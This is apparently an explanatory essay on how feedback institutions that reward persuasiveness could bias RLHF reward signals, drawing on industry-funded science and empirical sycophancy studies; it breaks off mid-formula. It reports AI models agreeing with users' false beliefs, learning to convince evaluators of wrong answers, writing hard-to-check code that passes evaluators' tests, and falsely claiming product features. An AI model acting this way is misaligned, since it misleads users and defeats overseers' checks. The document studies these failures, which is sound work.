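# How institutions that reward persuasiveness over truth would corrupt AI training signals

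## How feedback becomes a training signal, and where institutions enter it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text from a large collection of human writing, which gives it wide knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. In post-training, developers adjust the model using feedback on its responses, such as which of two answers a paid worker preferred, whether a user pressed the thumbs-up button, or the score an answer earned under a written grading scheme.

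A feedback supplier is the organisation that chooses the raters, writes their instructions, or provides the clicks, votes or sales that developers use as feedback. It may be the AI developer, a labelling contractor, a business that runs a chatbot for its customers, an advertiser or a government. Some of these organisations do better when people are correctly informed, while others do better when people are pleased, convinced or ready to buy, and gain just as much if the belief behind a purchase is false.

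The resulting thesis is that if a feedback supplier benefits from persuasion regardless of the truth, its feedback will reward persuasion, and training will amplify it. A response is persuasive to the extent that it wins its audience's approval, belief or action, whether or not it is true. Nobody has to want falsehood for feedback to reward persuasion, because a supplier that is indifferent to truth will reward true responses only when they persuade.

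The thesis is that the supplier's incentive shapes the feedback, and the feedback shapes the model's behaviour. The first step can fail, because raters may take pride in getting things right or a contract may pay for accuracy. The second step is mostly mathematics and is much easier to describe precisely.

### When persuading and informing coincide

A supplier that cares only about persuasion can still supply good feedback if the audience checks the claim before judging it. A programmer who asks for a function and runs it finds out within seconds whether it works. Broken code wins no approval, however plausible it looks, so the best way to persuade the programmer is to be right. Someone who asks whether a supplement will help them sleep has little to go on beyond the answer's tone, its fluency, and how well it fits what they already thought. They may find out a month later whether the supplement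 works, but by then they have already given the answer a thumbs-up.

In mathematics and code, where answers can be checked, developers can often replace human opinion with a unit test or a proof checker. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat such automatic checks differently from rewards learned from human preferences. If a checker gives a wrong answer a high score, someone specified it badly, whereas a learned reward that favours wrong answers may accurately record what the raters liked.

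The failure researchers have studied most is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts call for correction. For their mathematics, Shapira and colleagues define it more narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, either outright ("I think the answer is X") or through the framing of a question. Under this definition, a model that gets a date wrong when nobody has hinted at an answer is not sycophantic. Persuasiveness is broader than sycophancy, since a sales pitch can talk a customer out of a correct belief without agreeing with anyone.

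### From choices to scores

The standard way to train on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows requests. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's own responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each recording which of two responses a person ranked higher. Such records are called preference data.

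The researchers next trained a second network, the reward model, on those pairs. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from where it started.

Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

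P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Solving the formula for the reward gap gives ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds, where P is the win rate. Training the reward model finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Whether a response is true affects this calculation only by affecting which response the raters chose.

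That effect can be considerable. On tasks where the answer should have come from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%). OpenAI was evaluating its own model, but the result is consistent with how RLHF works. RLHF trains models to produce whatever raters reward, and these raters' instructions mentioned truthfulness.

### How training amplifies a preference

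The last step of RLHF has an exact solution in the ideal case. The developer wants the highest average reward, minus a charge for moving away from the starting, or base, model. The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let the charge be 1/β for each unit of divergence. A large β means a small charge, so β measures optimisation pressure: how hard training pushes the model towards high-scoring responses. The best possible model then satisfies

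new probability of a response ∝ base probability × exp(β × r)

where ∝ means "in proportion to", since the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the proof, which is short. With some rearranging, maximising the developer's objective becomes the same problem as minimising the KL divergence between the new model and the reweighted distribution above. The minimum is zero, and the new model reaches it only by being that distribution. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for the charge itself, so their β is the inverse of the one used by Shapira and colleagues and in the formula above.)

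Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Raters compare an agreeing response with a correcting one and prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time. The reward gap is therefore ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β × 0.405), or 1.5 to the power β, which is about 7.6 at β = 5. The odds rise from 3:7 to about 3.25:1, so the model now agrees with the false belief about 76% of the time.

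The same arithmetic for other preferences and pressures gives:

| Raters who prefer agreement | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 2 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 49% | 76% | 96% |
| 52% | 0.080 | 33% | 39% | 49% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | −0.405 | 16% | 5% | 0.7% |

The pressures in the table are realistic. Rafailov and colleagues used settings equivalent to β = 10 by default and β = 2 for summarising text. Even a faint bias deserves attention, because a 52% preference under high pressure does about as much damage as a 60% preference under low pressure. The bottom row is encouraging, since it shows that the same process will amplify a preference for correction just as readily as one for agreement.

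Developers can also apply pressure without retraining the model. In best-of-N, the system draws N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose every agreeing response scores a little above every correcting one, so that one agreeing response among the N is enough to win. If each response has a 30% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one of four agrees is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76% again. The size of the scoring gap doesn't affect this result, so it is the same whether raters prefer agreement 52% or 60% of the time.

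Removing the reward model does not help either. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model on the preference pairs in one step, but it has the same optimum and so produces the same bias.

### What the example assumes

The example gives every agreeing response one score and every correcting response another. Real scores vary within each group, and the variation can reverse the outcome. Suppose nine in ten corrections lose to agreement 60% of the time, while the tenth is so clear and well put that it wins 99% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons, but corrections now have the higher average reward, because a 99% win rate implies a gap of 4.6 points and a 60% win rate only 0.4. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, agreement rises exactly when the average of exp(β × r) is higher among agreeing responses than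 among correcting ones. At low pressure, this amounts to comparing average rewards. At high pressure, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome in either direction.

The result also depends on the base model. If the model has already learned the answer and agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same 60% preference and β = 5 would raise that to about 7%. That is a sevenfold rise, but most users would still get the correction.

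Another assumption is that all raters share the same tastes. A 60% win rate for agreement could come from raters who each prefer it 60% of the time, or from 60% of raters who always prefer it and 40% who never do. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same number to both cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring such differences can bias the reward and leave the trained model poorly matched to the population it is meant to serve.

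The formula also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that deployed systems have neither. They believe the direction of the effect still holds. They define "reward tilt" as the amount by which a reward favours agreement over correction, and they measured a positive tilt on a substantial share of test prompts. The tilt need not favour any side of a public argument. Raters who like to see users affirmed will reward agreement with both climate sceptics and climate activists, so a dataset that balances the two sides can still teach the model to agree with whoever is asking.

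### Four points where institutions enter

None of the mathematics says where the raters' 60% comes from. An institution can influence it, or bypass it, at four points:

1. choosing and paying the raters;
2. writing the instructions or the rubric;
3. supplying the outcome that counts as success;
4. weighting the signals and deciding which model to release.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. They chose people partly by how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own and, to save money, had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Hiring through intermediaries is still normal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions "data work platforms" whose workers do preference selection and safety evaluation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes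 that such workers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that the platform's contracting process determines who does the work.

The usual quality checks offer limited protection. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the two main ones: comparing raters' answers with "gold" answers written by the designers, and measuring how often raters agree with each other. The gold answers are only as accurate as the people who wrote them, and agreement among raters is evidence of truth only if their errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these errors may not be independent, because raters who work under the same conditions can be biased in the same direction at the same time. A bonus tied to customer satisfaction would be one such condition, and it would lead raters to agree more often on less accurate judgments.

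Instructions can also shape what raters reward, and they do so more openly. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation it reversed the order because, as Ouyang and colleagues explain, the team really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. They also suspected that the model hedged on questions with a plain answer partly because raters had been instructed to reward humility. Coyne points out that even the wording of a question assigns the rater a role. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" gives the employer's opinion, while a rater asked whether a response is true, given what they know, provides evidence.

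Increasingly, the instructions are a rubric and a language model does the grading. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of feedback in fields where no automatic check exists. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe how the reward is usually calculated. Each criterion has a positive or negative weight, an LLM judge decides whether the response meets it, and the reward is the sum of the weights met divided by the sum of the positive weights. Under a rubric that gives 3 points for stating the correct fact and 5 for affirming the user's view, a blunt correction of a user's error earns 3/8 and a warm endorsement of it earns 5/8. The rubric's writer introduces this bias by choosing the weights, and no human rater is involved.

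Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerates a good deal of error in the judge. In one medical test, a model trained with a cheap judge scored 0.45, against 0.46 for one trained with a much more expensive judge, though very weak judges did harm. All four authors list an affiliation with Handshake AI, which supplies training data, so they have some interest in the economics of grading. The result is reassuring about judges that misread a rubric, but not about a biased rubric, because a flawless judge would still apply the 3 and the 5 exactly as written.

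At the third point, the institution supplies an outcome and the developer counts it, so the developer needs no paid raters. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report a live example from Meta, their employer. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a response a heart, the "Love" reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They chose the signal partly because it correlated with commercial success. When the share of hearts among a new user's reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

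Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a model, giving the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 beside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users with at least a million prompts each. At the middle weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and the average helpfulness score fell by about 4%. At the highest, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by about 16%. The tone became more cheerful, and the version with the highest weight began saying goodbye for no reason, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The researchers noticed that the heart reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers and judged it useful mainly for tone, but they gave no accuracy figures for the three trained models. The experiment therefore shows that a reward that doesn't track truth changed a deployed product, but not whether it made the product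 less truthful.

Business customers can also supply outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues observed that a company building on OpenAI's models might want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, even though its users may not want that.

The fourth point is the least visible from outside. Developers combine several rewards, and the signals' "relative weighting" shapes the behaviour that emerges from training, as OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. An invented example shows how sensitive the balance can be. Suppose an accuracy reward favours correction by half a point and a user-approval reward favours agreement by one point. With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on approval, the combined reward slightly favours correction, and the model from the earlier example goes from 30% agreement to about 25%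 at β = 5. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it goes to about 41%, even though the raters' judgements are the same.

Release decisions add further pressure toward approval. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. Han and colleagues therefore proposed using the score to block releases that would please users less, though only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Choosing among finished models by such a score is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single responses. A company that trained four candidates with no reward for approval would still select for approval if it released the one users liked best.

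## Industry-funded science: how selection biases knowledge without lies

Choosing which finished model to release can favour approval over accuracy even when all the ratings behind the choice are honest. This kind of selection has a much longer history in science. Companies have paid for research into their own products for decades, and philosophers, sociologists and medical researchers have worked out how a sponsor can shift what people believe even when each scientist reports their findings honestly.

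### What the norms of science were meant to protect

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) wrote that the goal of science is "the extension of certified knowledge", meaning logically consistent statements confirmed by observation. He thought four norms served this goal. Under universalism, scientists judge a claim by the same criteria whoever makes it. Under what he called communism, findings belong to the whole community, so scientists have a duty to publish them. Under disinterestedness, they must not distort their work for their own advantage. Under organised scepticism, they must suspend judgement until they have checked a belief against evidence and logic.

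Merton thought scientists act disinterestedly because other experts can check their results, so false claims rarely benefit the people who make them. He found no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. They want recognition, and they fight over who discovered something first.

Merton also saw that this protection depends on scientists answering mostly to each other, unlike doctors and lawyers, whose clients cannot judge their advice. If a lay audience becomes the one that matters, he argued, scientists gain incentives to evade the norms. That audience is in the position of the customer who cannot test the sleep supplement, rather than the programmer who can run the code.

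### Sharing only the convenient results

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The following year, researchers showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. The heads of six major American tobacco companies agreed to counter such findings with science, and in 1954 their new research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It promoted studies that favoured the industry and questioned the others, although the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

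Many other things slowed tobacco regulation, including political donations and the popularity of smoking among doctors and legislators. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) therefore uses a simulation to test what selective sharing could do on its own.

In the model, scientists compare two actions, such as two medical treatments. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse than A. Each starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it several times and share the results with their neighbours in a network. The scientists then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policymakers start out doubting B and run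 no experiments, but they listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B happened to do badly.

The propagandist invents nothing and does not influence the scientists. Yet under many settings, the scientists become almost certain that B is better while the policymakers become almost certain that it is worse.

A rough calculation with settings from the simulation shows why. Suppose 20 scientists each try B ten times. By chance, about 26% of these studies will have fewer than five successes, which gives the propagandist just over five misleading studies per round. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of B by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same ratio. The average study has one more success than failure (5.5 against 4.5), while the average misleading study has about three more failures than successes.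 The misleading studies together therefore cancel out roughly 16 average studies, and a policymaker who listens to only ten of the 20 scientists will drift towards the false belief.

Larger studies are the best defence. If each scientist tried B 1,000 times, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way. Adding more scientists may not help, because a policymaker with time to consult ten of them gains nothing from the rest, while the propagandist gets more misleading results to choose from.

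The tobacco companies also funded their own research and published it only when it suited them. In the simulation, a propagandist who can fund 1,000 tries of B does best by running 1,000 studies of one try each. About 450 will fail, and publishing only those makes it look as if B never works. Withholding the other results breaks Merton's norm that findings belong to everyone, but when a sponsor only passes on other people's published work, every scientist can be following all four norms. Weatherall and colleagues found that passing on others' work was cheaper than funding new studies and often more effective, particularly when many scientists are working on a hard problem.

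Selection can slow learning even without malice. The team replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, much as American broadcasting rules required between 1949 and 1987. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported every result.

A simulation can show that the strategy works in principle, but the claim that it worked for tobacco rests on historians' work. The simulated policymakers are also rather trusting. They never discount the propagandist's reports, and they count a study twice if it reaches them by two routes. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist's influence, but the pattern remained.

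### Funding the researchers whose methods already suit

A sponsor can also influence which honest research gets done. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts with drugs that suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks begin with an arrhythmia, so suppressing arrhythmias seemed a sensible way to prevent heart attacks. Cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and others counted arrhythmias, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

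Drug manufacturers funded the researchers who counted heartbeats. With this money the researchers published many papers, and they later wrote textbooks, organised conferences and sat on government advisory panels. When one of them, a cardiologist named Winkle, noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people.

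Morganroth had favoured the same method before any company hired him. Industry scientists often object that suspicion of their work is irrational, since they have the same training and ethics as other scientists. Holman and Bruner can accept that they do, because their argument doesn't require any scientist to change their mind for money.

In their simulation, 20 researchers compare no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher's method makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. The researchers learn from one another's results, and occasionally a newcomer replaces one of them and copies an existing researcher's method. Each researcher's chance of being copied is proportional to the number of trials they run. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin,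 such as three percentage points.

Suppose 20 potential mentors run 75 trials each, and three of them use a method that makes the drug look better than it is. A newcomer has a 15% chance of learning that method. If the company pays for another 100 trials by each of the three, the chance rises to 29%. Later newcomers then have more such mentors to learn from, so the method's advantage grows over time.

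In Holman and Bruner's simulations, even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option. The company had no effect when everyone used the same method, because it had nothing to choose between. But variety in methods was a risk even without funding, and many runs with moderate variety ended in the wrong consensus.

They also tested a public agency that funds the most productive researchers. The agency made matters worse, because company money had already made the researchers the company favoured more productive. It did better when it ignored industry-funded trials in choosing whom to fund. These results and the tobacco simulation are not fully independent, since Bruner worked on both and both adapt earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman.

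### Rewarding publication without a sponsor

Smaldino and McElreath argue in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) that bad methods spread even without a sponsor if scientists advance their careers by publishing, because laboratories that publish more train more students and attract more imitators.

Their main evidence concerns statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Statisticians have urged psychologists to increase power since 1962. Across 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was only 24% and showed no sign of improving. That fits the argument but does not prove it, so they also simulated 100 competing laboratories.

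Nobody in the simulation cheats. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals accept positive results on new hypotheses but never negative ones. Laboratories differ in effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. For a laboratory that detects 80% of true effects and tests only new hypotheses, their formulas give:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies begun per 100 time steps | Findings published | Share of findings that are false |
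|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 63 | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 76 | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 68 | 88% |

The most careless laboratory published more than eight times as much as the careful one. When new laboratories inherited the methods of the most successful old ones, effort fell and false findings came to dominate the literature.

Replication of other laboratories' studies slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and the original laboratory lost 100 times as much from a failed replication as it gained from a new finding. Under frequent replication, careful laboratories could do better on average, but a few careless ones always escaped detection and had the highest scores. Selecting from the top of the ranking favoured them, much as best-of-N can favour a response for the one feature that the reward model scores too highly.

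The outcome depends on publication being the only route to success. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many hiring committees look at quality, and that in some fields this may be enough to keep standards up. Where it isn't, the harm extends beyond science, because propagandists like the tobacco industry's need small, unreliable studies.

### What sponsored trials report

Medical researchers have measured how sponsored studies differ from others. The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021) reports that these papers compared more than 8,000 trials. A risk ratio of 1.27 means the outcome was 27% more common in industry-sponsored studies.

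| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | Moderate |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | Low |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | Very low |

The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion. Conclusions also matched the results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83). Yet Lundh and colleagues found no difference on most standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and sponsored studies did better on blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who received which treatment). Someone checking the trials one at a time would therefore find little to object to.

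*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors, and found that a drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid. Comparing the same drugs addresses the possibility that companies pay to test drugs they have good reason to think will work. In one example that ScienceBlog reported, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, Effexor's maker, but in only one of three others. Three trials are very few, but Oostrom's estimate draws on many more drugs. Observable differences in how the trials were run did not explain the gap, but selective publication explained an important part of it.

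Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, including Lundh, are working on a larger project, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. They have assembled 4,936 trials and grouped similar ones for comparison. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), where a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials reported larger benefits. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, still cites the 2017 review's figure of 1.34.

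Sponsors can also get favourable results by choosing the comparison. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a treatment is not much worse than another, which is easier to show than that it is better. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* found favourable results in 55 of 57 industry-funded trials that tested for non-inferiority or equivalence. Sponsors can bias what is known by choosing which questions to fund, even if the research itself is excellent. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% focused on lack of physical activity and only 10% on highly processed food.

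Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, proposes abandoning the idea of funding bias. He presents a case in which industry-funded studies did not differ as critics would expect, and he warns against stigmatising research for its origin. He is right that a trial's sponsor does not show that the trial is wrong. But averages over thousands of trials can still reveal a bias, and selection would produce one even if every trial were sound.

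### Why seeking credit can still serve truth

Some philosophers have defended self-interest in science. Philip Kitcher argued in the 1990s that scientists who compete for credit may divide their labour better than scientists who care only about truth. He wrote that a community can make "good epistemic use of the grubbiest motives", a phrase that Holman and Bruner quote.

Suppose ten scientists can choose between a method with a 60% chance of solving a problem and an independent one with a 30% chance. For simplicity, assume that extra workers don't improve either chance. If all ten choose the better method, the community succeeds 60% of the time. Now suppose that whenever a method works, one of its users, picked at random, gets the credit. As the better method gets crowded, the other becomes more attractive, and the scientists settle with seven on the better method and three on the other.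 The chance that at least one method works is then 72%.

Michael Strevens made a related case in 2003 for the priority rule, under which the first discoverer gets nearly all the credit. He argued that because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, the rule encourages scientists to spread themselves usefully across projects.

In both arguments, scientists can be vain without harming science, because they earn credit only for real discoveries. A tobacco company is rewarded when people keep buying cigarettes, which they may do even if its claims are false. The two incentives therefore differ in whether they penalize being wrong. Academic credit can also stop penalizing error. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, journals reward positive results and false ones usually go undetected, so competition for credit makes knowledge less reliable.

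### The same selection in preference data

The parallel with AI training is an analogy, since none of these studies involved training a model or showed that a feedback supplier has behaved like a tobacco company. Raters correspond to the honest scientists, the feedback supplier to the sponsor, and the reward model to the policymakers, who learn from whatever evidence reaches them.

Selective sharing would mean passing on only some of the comparisons. Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons between agreeing with a user's false belief and correcting it, and prefer the correction in 600. A supplier delivers all 400 comparisons in which agreement won but only 300 of the 600 in which correction won, perhaps because it filters out responses that customers complained about. Agreement wins 57% of the delivered comparisons. If the earlier model, which starts out agreeing 30% of the time, were trained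 at β = 5, the full data would cut its agreement to 5%, while the filtered data would raise it to 64%, even though every remaining judgement is genuine. A company that tests many model versions in private and publishes only its best leaderboard score is selecting in a similar way.

Industrial selection would work through the choice of raters. If half of them prefer the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time and the other half do so 40% of the time, they are neutral as a group, and training leaves the model agreeing with users 30% of the time. If the supplier then gives more work to raters whose choices match customer satisfaction scores, the first group might make 80% of the comparisons. Raters would then prefer agreement in 56% of comparisons, and the same training would take the model to 59%, although no rater has changed their mind. A supplier could get a similar result by choosing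 questions whose answers raters cannot check, or by pairing polished flattery with clumsy corrections, as a drug company might test its product against a weak rival.

Paying raters per comparison is enough to select for output. A rater who looks up facts completes fewer comparisons per hour than one who goes by tone. If a platform gives more work to its fastest raters, and newcomers learn from them, fact-checking will become rarer even if no one discourages it. A second rater could catch some of the errors, but only one person rated most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT.

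The simulated policymakers could also hear from scientists directly, whereas a reward model learns what raters prefer only from the comparisons it receives. But developers can check their evidence far more cheaply than medical researchers can. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a late-stage industry-funded drug trial, while a developer can ask for the discarded comparisons or pay new raters to judge a random sample. Someone other than the supplier would have to choose those raters. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested a similar reform.

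## Preference datasets: when raters reward agreement over accuracy

The calculations so far have used invented figures, such as 60% of raters preferring a response that endorses a user's false belief. Several teams have tried to measure what real raters do. The real figures matter even where nobody gains from flattery, because a supplier that filters comparisons or favours certain raters adds to any existing bias.

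### What raters and reward models chose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. The team worked at Anthropic, which had collected the data. They asked GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a response's features determine its score.

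This simple model predicted 71% of the choices the researchers had held back, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether a response was chosen. Truthfulness also improved a response's chances, though no single feature changed them by more than about six percentage points.

Each of these effects applies to two responses that are otherwise alike. But when the user is wrong, a response that matches the user's belief has to be less truthful. The regression therefore shows two conflicting preferences, but not which is stronger.

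Sharma and colleagues gathered 266 misconceptions and compared responses that agreed with the user against responses that corrected the user. For each misconception, they sampled 4,096 agreeing responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest, so the corrections faced unusually strong competition. The reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, so part of the 95% reflects a preference for explanations. On the hardest misconceptions, though, even the explained correction scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's belief, which should have made a correction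 easier to accept.

Optimizing for high scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the Claude 2 reward model picked the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the chosen responses were less likely to follow users' suggested answers or repeat users' mistakes. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback on a piece of work to whether the user liked it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

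In a harder test, the team took the most difficult misconceptions and drew 4,096 responses to each from a model they had told to be sycophantic. The Claude 2 reward model picked a truthful response for only about 25% of these misconceptions, while a perfect judge of truth would have picked one for about 75%.

### Rewards that cannot check the facts

A reward that is often inaccurate might teach a model to sound right instead of being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, computing students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. Correct judgements earned more than incorrect ones ($3 instead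 of $1.50 in the reading task), so the evaluators had no financial reason to approve a persuasive falsehood.

The team trained its reading model against two different reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare responses from two models. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators also tended to check programs with a few simple tests. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably:

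| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, known as the false-positive rate, rose by about 24 percentage points in reading and 18 in programming. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests. Wen and colleagues checked whether evaluators had stopped trying, and found that they spent as much time as before or slightly more.

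Other researchers later examined the published code and argued that the set-up had produced much of the effect. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded convincing. The language model was given only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. The critics estimated that 86 to 89% of these excerpts did not contain enough information to settle the question, so the model could learn to argue but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

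The critics repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and gave both models the whole passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they hid the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They re-ran only one of the three experiments and used no human evaluators. They found a milder fault in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

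The original team replied that the flawed reward was intentional. They argued that people with limited time cannot check a long article either, and that they had not told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts.

The critics are right that the reading experiment reveals little about a developer whose reward model has access to the evidence. It is more informative about a supplier whose raters, like the customer asking about a sleep supplement, cannot check what they are told. The criticism applies less to the programming result, but nobody has repeated that experiment with the faults removed.

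*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this kind of training changes what a model knows or only what it is willing to claim. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for truth. The main test is a simulated shop where an assistant can see a table of product features and the customer can see only the prices. The assistants had been trained a few months earlier for *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), using ratings given at the end of each conversation, before the customer found out what they had bought. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave the ratings.

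Before training, one assistant claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 12% of cases where the table showed that the product lacked it. After training, it did so in 68% of such cases. Where the table gave no information about the feature, the rate rose from 21% to 85%.

To find out whether the assistant had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues also put each claim to it as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They combined the two measurements in what they call the Bullshit Index:

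index = 1 − |correlation between the model's probability and its claim to the customer|

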